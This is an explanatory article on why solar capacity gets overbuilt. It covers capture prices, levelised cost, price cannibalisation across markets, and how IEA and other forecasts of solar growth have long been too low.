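# Forecasting solar build-out: why too much is built and how forecast error decides where the money goes

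## How does a solar farm earn money, and what counts as overbuilding?

Solar build-out is the growth of solar power capacity, from panels on roofs to plants that cover several square kilometres. Most of the world's new power capacity is now solar. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, the yearly cost survey of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), puts solar additions in 2025 at about 511 gigawatts (GW), which brought the world total to more than 2,393 GW (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). Plants larger than one megawatt made up 58% of the additions.

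Solar developers rely on forecasts because a plant takes years to plan and then runs for decades. Before building, a developer has to estimate what the plant will cost, how much it will produce and what people will pay for its electricity in, say, 2045. Lenders check those estimates, and governments make their own when they set targets and plan power lines. If many of these forecasts are too optimistic at once, too much capacity arrives together and prices fall below cost. This has happened to both solar farm owners and panel factories. The harm from such an error depends on how a solar farm earns money and on what "too much" means, since a plant can be a bad investment for its owners and still benefit everyone else.

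### Capacity, energy and the wholesale price

Capacity is the most power a plant can deliver at one moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, and plant owners mostly sell energy. A 100 MW plant running at full power for one hour produces 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). Night, cloud and low winter sun keep solar plants far below full power for most of the year, so a 100 MW plant on a sunny European site might produce 170,000 MWh a year, equivalent to 1,700 hours at full power. That is 19% of what it would produce at full power all year. IRENA's 2025 average for new large solar plants worldwide was 16.5%.

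Most European owners sell this energy, directly or through a trader, in a day-ahead auction. *The Price Impacts of Renewable Power* (Brown and Reguant, 2026) describes how the auction works in Spain. Producers and buyers submit offers for each hour of the next day. The market operator ranks the producers' offers from lowest to highest price and accepts them in that order until supply meets demand. Every accepted producer receives the same price for that hour.

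Suppose buyers want 25,000 MW in a given hour. Wind and solar owners offer 12,000 MW at about zero, because they pay nothing for fuel. Nuclear owners offer 7,000 MW at 10 euros per MWh, and gas plants offer 10,000 MW at 80 euros. Economists call this ranking of offers from lowest to highest price the merit order. The operator needs 6,000 MW of gas to meet demand, so the price is 80 euros, and solar owners receive that price too. *The impact of renewable energies on wholesale electricity prices* (Quintana, 2024), a Banco de España study, found that gas plants still set the Spanish price in most hours. When wind and solar alone can meet demand, the price falls to around zero. Spain had no hours with a zero or negative price in 2019, but they made up 15% of hours in the first half of 2024.

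### The price that solar actually receives

The average market price therefore says little about a solar plant's income. What matters is the capture price, the average price weighted by when the plant produces:

$$\text{capture price} = \frac{\sum_t q_t S_t}{\sum_t q_t}$$

Here $q_t$ is the plant's output in hour $t$ and $S_t$ is the market price in that hour. Suppose a plant produces 80 MWh at noon, when the price is 10 euros per MWh, 20 MWh in the late afternoon, when it is 60, and nothing at night, when it is 80. The plant earns 2,000 euros for 100 MWh, so its capture price is 20 euros per MWh. The plain average of the three prices is 50, so the capture rate, which is the capture price divided by the average price over all hours, is 40%.

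Chatziandreou and Karbach (2026), in *Pricing and Semi-static Hedging of Green Pay-as-produced Power Purchase Agreements*, matched hourly German electricity prices with a weather-based index of national solar output. In 2025, the average price over all hours was 89.33 euros per MWh and the solar capture price was 47.40, a capture rate of 53%, down from 77% two years earlier. One megawatt of solar would have earned about 42,300 euros over the year at market prices, compared with nearly 80,000 if the same energy had sold at the all-hours average.

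Published capture rates use different denominators. S&P Global (2023) divides the solar price by the around-the-clock price, as we do here. Chatziandreou and Karbach divide by an average that gives more weight to hours of high demand, so they report 51% for Germany in the same year.

### Curtailment, merchant sale and long-term contracts

Curtailment is output that a plant could have produced but held back, either because the grid operator ordered it to or because its owner chose to. An owner without a subsidy has good reason to switch off when the price is negative, since selling then costs money. In Spain, Brown and Reguant explain, the grid operator orders curtailment because the auction treats the mainland as a single zone and ignores the limits of the lines inside it. Once the auction closes, the operator, Red Eléctrica, checks whether the network can carry the result. Where it cannot,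 Red Eléctrica orders some plants to produce less and others to produce more. A plant that has to reduce its output to relieve a congested line gives back the day-ahead price, so it earns nothing for the energy it held back.

The owner of a merchant project sells electricity at the market price, with no long-term fixed price. The main private alternative is the power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to sell a plant's electricity on agreed price terms. In the "pay-as-produced" form that Chatziandreou and Karbach study, the buyer takes whatever the plant generates and pays a fixed price $K$ per MWh. Over the life of the contract, the buyer gains or loses the sum of $q_t(S_t - K)$, where $q_t$ is the plant's output in period $t$ and $S_t$ is the market price in that period.

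Such a contract only partly frees the owner from forecasting. Chatziandreou and Karbach show that the fair fixed price, at which neither side expects to gain, is the expected capture price over the contract. A buyer who expects solar to earn half the average price will therefore offer about half the average price. For German solar in 2025, they put the average monthly gap between the market price and the capture price at 24.9 euros. Of this, 21.6 euros came from the ordinary daily pattern of solar output and prices, which a buyer can partly hedge with standard futures contracts. The other 3.4 euros came from sunnier hours also being cheaper than usual for their time of day, which standard futures do not cover. Somebody still has to predict the capture price, and PPAs often end well before the plant does, which leaves the owner exposed to the market in the later years.

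### The price that a plant needs

Whether a capture price of 47 euros is good or bad depends on cost. The usual yardstick is the levelised cost, the average price per MWh that a plant must earn over its life to cover all its costs, including the return to its owners. Kost, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Levelized Cost of Electricity Renewable Energy Technologies*, a study from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, give the formula:

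$$\text{levelised cost} = \frac{I_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \dfrac{A_t}{(1+i)^t}}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} \dfrac{M_t}{(1+i)^t}}$$

$I_0$ is the cost of building the plant, $A_t$ the running cost in year $t$, $M_t$ the energy produced in that year, $n$ the plant's life in years and $i$ the yearly return, after inflation, that lenders and owners require. Dividing by $(1+i)^t$ converts a later sum into its value today. The energy is divided by the same factor, even though a megawatt-hour in 2050 is physically the same as one now. Kost and colleagues explain that the energy stands for the money from its sale, and later money is worth less.

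Take a 100 MW plant that costs 60 million euros to build, produces 170,000 MWh a year, costs 1.2 million euros a year to run and lasts 30 years. Its backers require 6%. Because every year is the same, the formula reduces to three steps:

- Repaying 60 million euros with a 6% return takes 30 equal payments of $60 \times 0.06 / (1 - 1.06^{-30})$, or about 4.36 million euros a year.
- Running costs bring the yearly total to 5.56 million euros.
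- Dividing by 170,000 MWh gives about 32.7 euros per MWh.

These inputs are realistic but favourable. The building cost is 600 euros per kilowatt, while Dardour and colleagues report 2025 averages of 667 dollars worldwide and 690 in Spain. They also report a higher levelised cost than the example's, at 44 dollars per MWh both worldwide and in Spain. This is partly because the plant in the example gets more sunshine and so produces more per megawatt than the world average. Running costs also differ, as IRENA assumes about 21 dollars per kilowatt a year in rich countries, compared with 12 euros in the example.

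The price a solar farm needs depends heavily on the return its investors require. In IRENA's model, the cost of capital for projects with all their revenue under contract ranges from about 3% in the safest countries to above 10% in the riskiest. The same plant would need 25.1 euros per MWh at 3% and 44.5 at 10%. Merchant projects pay roughly twice as much for capital as projects with long-term contracts, and doubling the return from 6% to 12% would raise the needed price from 32.7 to 50.9 euros. Losing 5% of output to unpaid curtailment would raise it much less, from 32.7 to 34.4 euros.

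Kost and colleagues point out that a low levelised cost does not make a plant profitable, because the formula leaves out revenue and the value of electricity in different hours. They also note that it requires figures for the plant's whole life, some of which the analyst can only predict. Profit depends on how the levelised cost compares with the capture price, which is also a forecast.

### Why the decision rests on a forecast

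In the example, 30 years of running costs are worth 16.5 million euros today. The owners therefore spend 60 million of a total 76.5 million, or 78%, before the first sale. When prices are low, a gas plant's owner can save money by burning less fuel, but a solar owner has no fuel bill to cut and cannot recover much of the building cost by dismantling the plant. Across the countries for which Dardour and colleagues break down the building cost, an average of 36% went to installation work and "soft" costs such as permits, design and financing, which have no resale value. The owner can sell the whole plant, but a buyer will pay only for its future income.

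Suppose the owners expected a capture price of 40 euros but get 25. Revenue is 4.25 million euros a year, which leaves 3.05 million after running costs, when they needed 4.36 million. Their return is about 3% instead of 6%. Discounted at the 6% they required, they have lost 18 million of their 60 million euros. Closing the plant would increase the loss, because it covers its running costs at any capture price above about 7 euros. If the owners cannot repay their loans, the plant may pass to the lenders, who will keep it running for the same reason. The low price therefore removes hardly any capacity from the market, and the effects of a forecast error made before construction can last for 30 years.

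Every day, solar companies also make operational forecasts, which predict a plant's output hours or days ahead, such as at two o'clock tomorrow afternoon. A trader uses the forecast to make an offer in the day-ahead auction and can correct it in the later intraday markets when a better weather forecast comes in. An error costs money, but only for that day. Investment forecasts predict a plant's average capture price, output and curtailment over its life, and the owner cannot reverse the decision to build in a later market. This reference is about investment forecasts.

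Who pays for a bad investment decision has changed over time. A regulated monopoly that built power plants could usually pass the cost on to its customers. In a competitive market, investors carry that risk themselves, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) study *Power Generation Investment in Electricity Markets* examines how they have responded.

### What counts as too much

Private overbuilding is capacity that does not earn its owners their required return. The example plant counts as privately overbuilt if its average lifetime income is below 32.7 euros per MWh, even if it never misses a loan payment.

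System overbuilding is capacity whose cost exceeds its benefit to the whole power system and the public. The benefits include fuel that other plants no longer burn, avoided emissions and less need for imported gas. The costs include the panels and what the grid operator spends to cope with them. Either kind of overbuilding can occur without the other. For example, a plant with a generous guaranteed price may be very profitable for its owners even though most of its output arrives when nobody needs it.

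Curtailment alone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because planners may also build surplus capacity on purpose. Extra panels that stand idle on bright days can be cheaper than more storage for dull days. IRENA's cost estimates for round-the-clock solar power include such a surplus.

The interests of solar farm owners and electricity buyers can diverge widely, as they have in Spain. Brown and Reguant used day-to-day and year-to-year changes in sun and wind to estimate what prices would have been with less renewable capacity. They found that the growth of solar between 2016 and 2024 lowered the average wholesale price by 18.02 euros per MWh but raised the cost of keeping the grid stable, which customers pay, by 5.86 euros. Buyers still saved 12.16 euros per MWh. The final wholesale price, including those grid costs, averaged 73.38 euros in 2024. A factory that uses 10,000 MWh a year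 would save about 120,000 euros annually.

The same fall in price reduces the owners' income. Quintana found that Spanish solar earns well below the average price and warned that this could keep investors from recovering their capital. This is evidence of falling revenue but not necessarily of losses, because a plant with a good PPA, or one that cost little to build, may still meet its target. For a merchant plant like the one in the example, though, a drop of 18 euros would lower the capture price from 43 to 25 euros, turning a sound investment into private overbuilding.

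Whether Spain also has system overbuilding is a harder question, which cannot be settled from the buyers' 12 euros alone. Much of that sum is revenue that power plant owners, including those of old nuclear and hydroelectric stations, have lost, so it cancels out when costs and benefits are added up for everybody. The estimate also holds everything else constant, but without the solar boom investors might have built other plants that lowered prices too. There is better evidence of a real benefit from 2026, when gas prices rose sharply. *Renewables shield Spanish consumers from elevated gas prices* (2026), by the energy research group Ember, found that Iberian power prices were largely unaffected, whereas in the first half of 2021 gas and Spanish electricity prices had both risen by around 50%. Solar owners are not paid for this protection, so it does not appear in their returns.

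BBVA Research's *Reaping the benefits of renewable energy in the Spanish economy* confirmed that solar revenue per unit had fallen. It found no clear evidence that lower prices were deterring investment in renewables, even though lower income should slow construction.

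## Why does each new solar farm lower the income of the others?

Solar plants in the same region all produce when the sun is high, so a new plant sells in the same hours as the existing ones and lowers the price for all of them. This fall in solar's capture price is called price cannibalisation. Anyone forecasting one solar farm's income must therefore also forecast how many others will be built. Yet valuations of renewable projects usually treat electricity prices as given, as Pustějovský and Hudik point out in *Renewable Energy Investments Under Cannibalization*.

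### One hour at midday

Suppose buyers want 25,000 MW at midday on a sunny day, and the price in euros per MWh is

$$P = 80 - 4Q$$

where $Q$ is solar output in GW. With no solar, the price is 80 euros. Each extra gigawatt displaces the most expensive plants still running, so the price falls by 4 euros. Real merit orders have steps, but a straight line makes the arithmetic easier.

| Solar output | Price per MWh | Income of all solar plants per hour |
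|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 60 euros | 300,000 euros |
| 10 GW | 40 euros | 400,000 euros |
| 15 GW | 20 euros | 300,000 euros |
| 20 GW | 0 euros | 0 euros |

At 10 GW, solar owners together earn 400,000 euros an hour. If developers add 5 GW, the price halves to 20 euros per megawatt-hour and the total drops to 300,000 euros. The new plants earn 100,000 of that, and the older plants earn 200,000 less than before for the same output. A developer deciding whether to build counts only the new plants' income, because the loss falls on other companies.

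The 200,000 euros go to the buyers, who now pay 20 euros less for each of the older plants' 10,000 MWh. Buyers save 500,000 euros in total, because the price falls for all 25,000 MWh. Another 200,000 euros of that saving comes from lower payments to the wind, nuclear and gas plants still running. The last 100,000 comes from buying 5,000 MWh from the new solar plants at 20 euros instead of from other plants at 40. Contracts can change who gains and who loses. If a household pays a fixed tariff, its electricity supplier keeps the saving until the tariff changes. If an older solar plant has a fixed-price PPA, the company that buys its output bears the loss.

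Most of this money only changes hands. The real saving is the fuel that other plants no longer burn. The displaced plants had running costs between 20 and 40 euros per MWh, so the new 5 GW saves about 150,000 euros an hour. If the same curve held in every sunny hour and the new plants needed 32.7 euros per MWh, like the example plant in the previous section, they would cost 163,500 euros an hour. Their owners would fall 63,500 euros an hour short, which is private overbuilding. The system would lose 13,500 euros an hour, because the plants would cost more than they save, before counting avoided emissions.

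Developers who had foreseen this would have stopped at about 11.8 GW, where the price is 32.7 euros. Up to that point, each addition lowers the older plants' income but still earns back its cost and saves more in fuel than it costs.

### Why solar falls further than the average price

López Prol and Schill (2020), in *The Economics of Variable Renewables and Electricity Storage*, separate two effects. The merit-order effect is the fall in the average electricity price as wind and solar grow. Cannibalisation is the additional loss that solar suffers because its output comes in the hours when prices fall most. Their formula for the value of a variable plant leads to a simple expression for the capture price:

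$$\text{capture price} = \bar{P} + \frac{\text{Cov}(P, q)}{\bar{q}}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average price over all hours, $\bar{q}$ is the plant's average output, and the covariance measures whether price and output tend to be high at the same time. When a country has little solar, the covariance can be positive because people use more electricity by day than at night, and solar then earns more than the average price. As solar grows, midday prices fall while night prices change little, and the covariance turns negative. In the previous section's example, where solar captured 20 euros against an average price of 50, the second term was minus 30.

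Wind suffers from this too, but less, because wind farms spread their output more evenly over the day and night.

### How fast does solar's value fall?

*The Market Value of Variable Renewables* (Hirth, 2013) shaped much of the later debate. It combined a review of earlier work, market data and a computer model of the power system, and expressed the results as capture rates.

In the German market data, solar earned 133% of the average price in 2006, when it supplied 0.4% of electricity consumption, and 105% in 2012, when it supplied 4.5%. The summer noon price was once 80% above the average, but only about 15% above it by 2012. In a companion paper on solar alone, Hirth reports a fall from 133% to 98% as solar's share rose from zero to 4.7%, a drop of more than seven percentage points for each point of market share. This comparison between years does not adjust for changes in fuel prices,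 wind output or demand. Hirth's regression, which tries to isolate the effect of market share, covers only wind.

To study higher shares of wind and solar than those seen at the time, Hirth built a model called EMMA, which covers Germany, France, Poland, Belgium and the Netherlands. For a given share of wind or solar, the model uses 2010 demand and weather to calculate the cheapest combination of power plants, storage and cross-border lines that can meet demand in every hour of the year. The price in each hour is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour. The "mid-term" version starts with existing power plants, and their owners can close them or build new ones. In the "long-term" version, investors build the whole system from scratch.

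With existing plants in place, solar's capture rate fell to slightly below 50% at a market share of 15%, while wind's reached a similar level only at 30%. Letting the rest of the system adjust fully over the long term raised wind's capture rate at a 30% share from about 50% to 65%, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

It is uncertain exactly how fast solar's capture rate falls as its share grows. In the earlier models that Hirth reviewed, the capture rate at a 9% share was 90% in California and 68% in Germany. EMMA also underestimated the capture rate of German solar in 2010, at 98% compared with 111% in the market. It left out hydroelectric reservoirs and demand that responds to ordinary price changes, both of which would support solar prices, so Hirth called the results conservative.

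Hirth concluded that wind and solar would struggle to compete on a large scale without fundamental technological breakthroughs, but solar has since become much cheaper than that conclusion assumed. Hirth expected solar electricity to cost around 100 euros per MWh by the time it reached a 15% share in Europe, while Dardour and colleagues put the 2025 average for new large plants at 44 dollars. Solar plants can now cover their costs at a much lower capture price, although that price still falls as more are built.

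### Does the fall come from the sun or from subsidies?

Brown and Reichenberg (2020), in *Decreasing market value of variable renewables can be avoided by policy action*, argue that studies like Hirth's find a falling value because they force a chosen amount of wind and solar into the model, which has the same effect as a subsidy. They say variable output, the usual explanation, only makes the fall faster.

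Their argument starts from a long-run equilibrium. If a technology makes a profit, more companies build it, and if it makes a loss, some leave. This continues until each technology's capture price equals its levelised cost. Suppose a government now wants more solar than the market would build. The additional plants need a subsidy of $\mu$ euros per MWh, so

$$\text{capture price} = \text{levelised cost} - \mu$$

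A higher target requires a larger subsidy and so means a lower capture price. If the government puts a price on carbon dioxide instead, the relation becomes

$$\text{capture price} = \text{levelised cost} + e \times \text{carbon price}$$

where $e$ is the plant's emissions in tonnes per MWh. For solar, $e$ is zero, so the capture price still equals the levelised cost. A gas plant that emits 0.35 tonnes per MWh adds 24.5 euros to its offer when the carbon price is 70 euros per tonne, and solar plants that sell in the same hours receive the higher price too. Midday prices may still drop to zero, but solar earns more in the morning and late afternoon, when fossil plants set the price.

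Brown and Reichenberg tested this by rebuilding Hirth's five-country model with newer costs, including 510 euros per kilowatt for solar. The model designs the system from scratch, apart from existing pumped hydro storage. When they raised the combined share of wind and solar by requiring a minimum share, the average capture price fell to zero at 50%. When they raised it by capping emissions instead, the price dipped slightly and then rose to just over 80 euros per MWh at 70%. Reaching a 50% share this way required a carbon price of 70 euros per tonne, and reaching 70% required more than 220.

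When the model was then allowed to add cross-border lines, batteries and underground hydrogen storage, the capture price under the emissions cap levelled off at around 71 euros per MWh. It stayed there as the share of wind and solar rose from 80% to 100%. The carbon price rose to 165 euros per tonne.

They also ran the experiment with nuclear power, which can produce at any hour. When they used subsidies to force in a small share of nuclear, its capture price was 34 euros per MWh, against a cost of 74 euros. At high shares, nuclear's capture price fell to zero too. This is good evidence for their main point that any technology loses value if someone builds more of it than the market can support.

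The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Hirth tested a carbon price of 100 euros per tonne but still fixed the share of wind. In that run, investors responded by building nuclear plants and coal plants with carbon capture, whose low running costs kept electricity prices down, so wind earned less than at 20 euros per tonne. When Hirth excluded those two options, wind could compete at shares above 30%. Brown and Reichenberg also excluded them. They acknowledge that nuclear and carbon-capture plants could limit how much wind and solar investors build, but the wind and solar plants that were built would still cover their costs.

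A carbon price doesn't keep solar's relative value high either. In Brown and Reichenberg's system with only wind and solar, a capture price of 71 euros per MWh is 62% of the average price of 114 euros. Wind and solar earn much less than the average, but they still cover their costs because the average is high enough. Consumers pay that high price, although the government can return the carbon revenue to them.

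### What the carbon price leaves open for a merchant investor

Other developers' mistakes can still hurt an owner, because the equilibrium result assumes that loss-making plants leave the market, and solar plants rarely do. If developers build 15 GW where 11.8 GW would pay, the surplus stays until demand grows or old plants wear out. A gigawatt built because of a bad forecast has the same effect on prices as one that a government pays for.

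Falling costs can also hurt an early owner, even if nobody misjudges the market. Brown and Reichenberg hold the cost of panels constant, so their analysis leaves this effect out. The 60-million-euro plant from the previous section needs 32.7 euros per MWh for a 6% return. If a similar plant later costs 25% less to build, its owners need only 26.3 euros for the same return, and competition would push the capture price towards that level. If the older plant earned 26.3 euros from its first year, it would return about 3.5% instead of 6%.

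The carbon price is also a risk, because a merchant owner who counts on 165 euros per tonne loses money if a later government settles for 60. Brown and Reichenberg acknowledge that investors face more risk with a carbon price alone than with a subsidy, and that this raises financing costs. They suggest combining a carbon price with a guaranteed premium, which could be close to zero if the carbon price were high enough. Scott and Claeys recommend a similar combination in *Solar and wind only cannibalise prices if you let them*, a paper from the Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises governments on energy policy. They warn that subsidies used in place of a carbon price crowd out merchant projects, because subsidised rivals push market prices below what an unsubsidised plant needs.

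### Storage and flexible demand

Batteries that charge at midday add demand in the hours when solar sells. In the 80-minus-4 example, suppose solar output is 15 GW and batteries charge at 3 GW. That leaves 12 GW for the rest of the market, so the price is 32 euros instead of 20, and solar income rises from 300,000 to 480,000 euros an hour. Electric cars that charge at noon have the same effect. When the batteries discharge in the evening, they lower the evening price, which reduces the average price and raises solar's capture rate further.

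This help has a limit, because storage owners earn their income from the price gap between cheap and expensive hours. Each new battery narrows that gap, just as each new solar plant lowers the midday price. Investors stop adding batteries when the gap no longer covers the cost of a new battery and the energy lost in charging and discharging.

Hirth tested pumped hydro storage, in which operators pump water uphill when electricity is cheap and release it through turbines later. At a 15% solar share, doubling the existing storage rather than having none raised solar's capture rate by five percentage points in the mid-term version and nine in the long-term version. Both gains are modest next to the fall of roughly half. Wind gained less because these reservoirs fill in six to eight hours, which suits solar's daily cycle better than windy spells that last for days. Hirth did not model the large,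 cheap batteries that investors can buy today.

Hirth found that storage reduced solar's value at low solar shares, because midday electricity was still expensive and stored electricity competed with solar for the high price. *When Does Storage Complement Solar?* (2026) proves a related result for households that pay more for grid electricity than they receive for selling it. A battery makes extra panels more valuable if charging it turns the household from a seller into a buyer during the cheap period, because each additional unit of solar then replaces a purchase. The battery makes extra panels less valuable if discharging it turns the household from a buyer into a seller during the expensive period.

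### Links between countries

A cross-border line can also bring in new buyers. Suppose two countries have the same price curve, but one has 15 GW of solar and a price of 20 euros, while the other has 5 GW and a price of 60. If a large enough line connects them, traders send 5 GW across and both prices settle at 40 euros. Solar income doubles to 600,000 euros an hour in the first country and falls from 300,000 to 200,000 in the second. If the second country also expands to 15 GW, the price is 20 euros on both sides, so traders have no reason to use the line and it no longer raises solar owners' income at midday.

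Hirth suspected in 2013 that German and Danish wind farms were benefiting from neighbours that had built little, and that this advantage would shrink as the neighbours caught up. Stiewe, Xu and colleagues measured the effect in *Cross-border cannibalization* (2024), using monthly data for 2015 to 2023 from 30 European price zones. Their solar estimates cover the 23 zones that had enough solar. They controlled for factors such as hydro storage, fuel prices and the match between solar output and demand, and gave more weight to neighbours with stronger links.

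When solar's share of a zone's consumption rose by one percentage point, its capture rate there fell by 1.39 points. When the share rose by one point in all neighbouring zones, the zone's capture rate fell by another 2.38 points. If solar captures 90% of the average price in a zone, that figure would drop to about 83% if the zone alone added five points of solar. It would drop to about 71% if all its neighbours also added five points, so an investor who studies only national plans would miss most of the fall.

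Better links between zones reduced the effect of a zone's own solar but increased the effect of its neighbours' solar. These changes cancelled out almost exactly, so well-connected and poorly connected zones both lost about 3.8 points. Wind power gained moderately from links because the wind often blows in one country and not in another, whereas the sun shines on neighbouring countries at nearly the same time.

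The combined figure is more reliable than its division between home and abroad. Hourly solar shares at home and in neighbouring countries had a correlation of 0.88, so their effects are hard to separate. When Stiewe and colleagues weighted all neighbours equally, the effects were 1.71 and 1.86 points, which add up to nearly the same total. Solar supplied only 3% of consumption in the average month of their sample, so applying the slope to a share of 20% or 30% is a guess. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) notes that there is little quantitative research on cannibalisation beyond Europe and the United States.

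More recent market data fit the pattern. Solar capture rates fell in nearly all European markets in 2024, according to pv magazine's *Solar growth drives cross-border cannibalization in Europe, says Enervis* (2025). New cross-border lines may still be worth building for other reasons. *European power market integration stagnates* (2025), from the Cologne energy research institute EWI, lists lower system costs and greater resilience among the benefits, but also describes frequent resistance to cross-border projects.

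These forces could combine in Finland, where solar is only starting to grow, there is a lot of wind power, and nuclear plants cannot easily reduce their output on sunny days. *Economic viability of large-scale solar PV implementation in the Nordic power market* (Kankanamge, Jääskeläinen and colleagues, 2026) modelled the Nordic and Baltic power systems in 2030 with different amounts of solar, including new demand from electric cars, district heating and hydrogen production. In these scenarios, large-scale solar growth across the region reduced Finnish solar's capture rate to 40% and could push summer prices close to zero.

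Solar's income improved when electric cars charged at the right times, and when panels stood upright facing east and west, because these produce more in the morning and evening, when prices are higher. According to Aalto University's *Rapid growth of solar power in Finland could crash summer electricity prices*, the scenarios add several gigawatts to Finland's existing plans for 2030, and Finnish wind and solar projects receive little government support. The researchers chose those amounts themselves, so the 40% figure is a warning of what owners would earn if they built that much, and investors who believed it would build less.

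## How accurate have forecasts of solar growth been?

For about two decades, the best-known projections of how much solar the world would build were too low, and some were several times too low. The forecasts for 2026 were too high, though by much less. In December 2025, the research company BloombergNEF (BNEF) expected the world to add almost as much solar in 2026 as in 2025. It now expects 15% less.

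Underestimating or overestimating solar growth can lead to overbuilding. A developer who underestimates how much solar others will build expects too high a capture price, and a panel manufacturer who overestimates it expects too many customers.

### How much solar did the world add in 2025?

Checking a forecast requires a count of what was built, and the main counts of solar capacity added in 2025 differ. IRENA's figure is 511 GW. The IEA counted 605 GW in April 2026, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and had raised this to 634 GW by November, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026). BNEF counts 655 GW, and the industry association SolarPower Europe counts 664 GW, according to PV Tech.

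Part of the difference comes from how each organisation measures a plant's capacity. Panels produce direct current (DC), which inverters convert into alternating current (AC) for the grid. Because panels rarely reach full power, developers usually install more of them than the inverters can handle at once. A plant's capacity is therefore higher in DC than in AC. For China in 2025, TaiyangNews reports close to 370 GW by the IEA's count and just over 315 GW in the Chinese government's AC figures.

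The highest and lowest counts of world solar installations differ by 153 GW, more than the fall that either BNEF or the IEA expects for 2026. A fair test therefore compares a forecast with a later count by the same organisation.

### The IEA's long-range projections

The IEA's yearly *World Energy Outlook* is one of the most widely used sources on the future of energy. Each of its several scenarios projects how energy use would develop under a given set of policies. For years, the central one was the New Policies Scenario. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes it as a world in which governments keep their present policies and renew them when they expire.

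Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the solar projections from successive Outlooks against the capacity actually added each year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) describes the graph, which then covered 13 editions. Actual additions climb ever more steeply, while each projection starts from the latest actual figure and then stays flat or falls. Hoekstra found this pattern in every Outlook since 2002, the first to project solar's growth.

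The projections below come from ScienceAlert, from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) and from a later pv magazine column by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland. The outcomes are the IEA's own counts.

| IEA projection | Projected solar additions | Actual solar additions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 50 GW a year from 2016 | About 74 GW in 2016 |
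| *World Energy Outlook 2018*, New Policies Scenario | 90 GW a year by 2035 | 634 GW in 2025 |
| *World Energy Outlook 2022*, net-zero scenario | A peak of 657 GW a year in 2040 | 634 GW in 2025 |

In 2016, the world added about 50% more solar capacity than the IEA had projected early that year. By 2025, it was adding seven times as much per year as the IEA's 2018 scenario showed for 2035.

The most thorough check is a peer-reviewed study from LUT University, *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025), which covers the IEA's Outlooks from 1993 to 2022. In their column, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer report that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of renewable electricity were far too low, especially for solar. The IEA evidently missed solar's rapid growth within a total that changed slowly.

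### Why were the projections so low?

Koomey traced the flat lines partly to how the IEA treated policy. In the 2018 Outlook, renewing policies that would otherwise expire raised solar additions in 2040 by about 50%, and much more ambitious policies roughly doubled that higher figure. Koomey concluded that policy was the main, and perhaps the only, driver of solar growth in the IEA's projections, so growth stopped unless governments did more. He asked why policies that had already produced ten years of rapid growth should suddenly produce none if they were kept in place.

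The flat lines also fit badly with falling costs. Solar's learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, has been 20% to 25%. If the world had added 100 GW a year for 20 years, starting from roughly 500 GW in 2018, cumulative production would have doubled more than twice and costs would have fallen by 40% to 50%. Koomey saw no reason why the number of buyers would stay flat when costs fell that much.

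The IEA may also have started from costs that were already out of date. A solar executive who compared its assumptions with industry data in the trade magazine PES accused it of consistently exaggerating solar's costs. The executive had a commercial interest, but independent researchers made similar mistakes, such as Hirth's expectation of 100 euros per MWh. Such an error can reinforce itself, because a model that starts with expensive panels projects few installations, which in turn slows the projected fall in cost.

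Another possible cause is a built-in limit on how much wind and solar a model can add. Koomey had helped find three levels of such limits in a US government model, and he suspected that the IEA's model had one too. The limits in the US model held back wind power even when the researchers added high carbon taxes. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer point to missing flexibility instead. The IEA's model appears to include large grid batteries but not home batteries or electric cars that can feed power back to the grid. It also makes little use of surplus solar power to produce hydrogen-based fuels. With fewer ways to use midday electricity, the model has less room for solar.

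The IEA's projections of solar growth flattened far too early. Projecting some limit is reasonable, because price cannibalisation lowers solar's income as its share grows. But solar only passed 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, so saturation cannot justify projecting that growth would stop in 2002 or 2010.

### Is it fair to judge scenarios as forecasts?

The IEA responds to critics that the Outlook's scenarios are not forecasts. They show what would follow from certain policies, and the IEA does not claim that governments will choose those policies. *Hits and Misses*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, accepts this distinction but argues that a scenario must be plausible to be of practical use.

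The IEA's answer is partly right. Many governments strengthened their support for solar after each Outlook was published, so a scenario that assumed unchanged policies should have been too low. But the scenarios that assumed much stronger policies were also too low. The ambitious scenario in the 2018 Outlook had roughly 200 GW of solar additions in 2040, and the world added three times that in 2025. The IEA built its 2022 net-zero scenario by working backwards from zero net emissions in 2050, and assumed whatever policies that goal requires. The world nearly reached that scenario's peak in annual solar additions 15 years early, without most of those policies.

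The IEA also publishes medium-term reports on renewables, which look about five years ahead and which it calls forecasts. These were too low as well. In *Solar PV grew faster than any other fuel in 2016*, the IEA expected the world to add about 1,000 GW of renewable capacity by 2022. That is 167 GW a year over six years, almost the same as the 165 GW added in 2016, so this forecast had the same flat line that Hoekstra found in the scenarios. The world actually added 280 GW in 2020.

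Evans (2021) reports in *‘Exceptional new normal’* that in May 2021 the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% from figures it had published six months before. For 2021, it expected nearly 40% more growth than it had a year earlier. Part of that increase is probably because the IEA made the older forecast in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. But Cuff reports in *IEA boosts renewables forecasts after record year in clean energy* that the IEA had also raised an earlier five-year forecast by 13%. If a forecaster's errors were random, about half of the revisions would be downward.

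These misses were much smaller than those in the long-range scenarios. Errors in yearly growth compound, so a forecast of no growth will be moderately too low after two years and several times too low after ten.

### Did other forecasters do better?

Most forecasts wrongly assumed that solar's growth would slow. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reported that academic and professional forecasters generally made this assumption for reasons such as solar's variable output and the difficulty of storing electricity. For its own price forecast, the paper assumed that cumulative panel production would keep growing by 32% a year, and warned that this gave high numbers compared with expert opinion.

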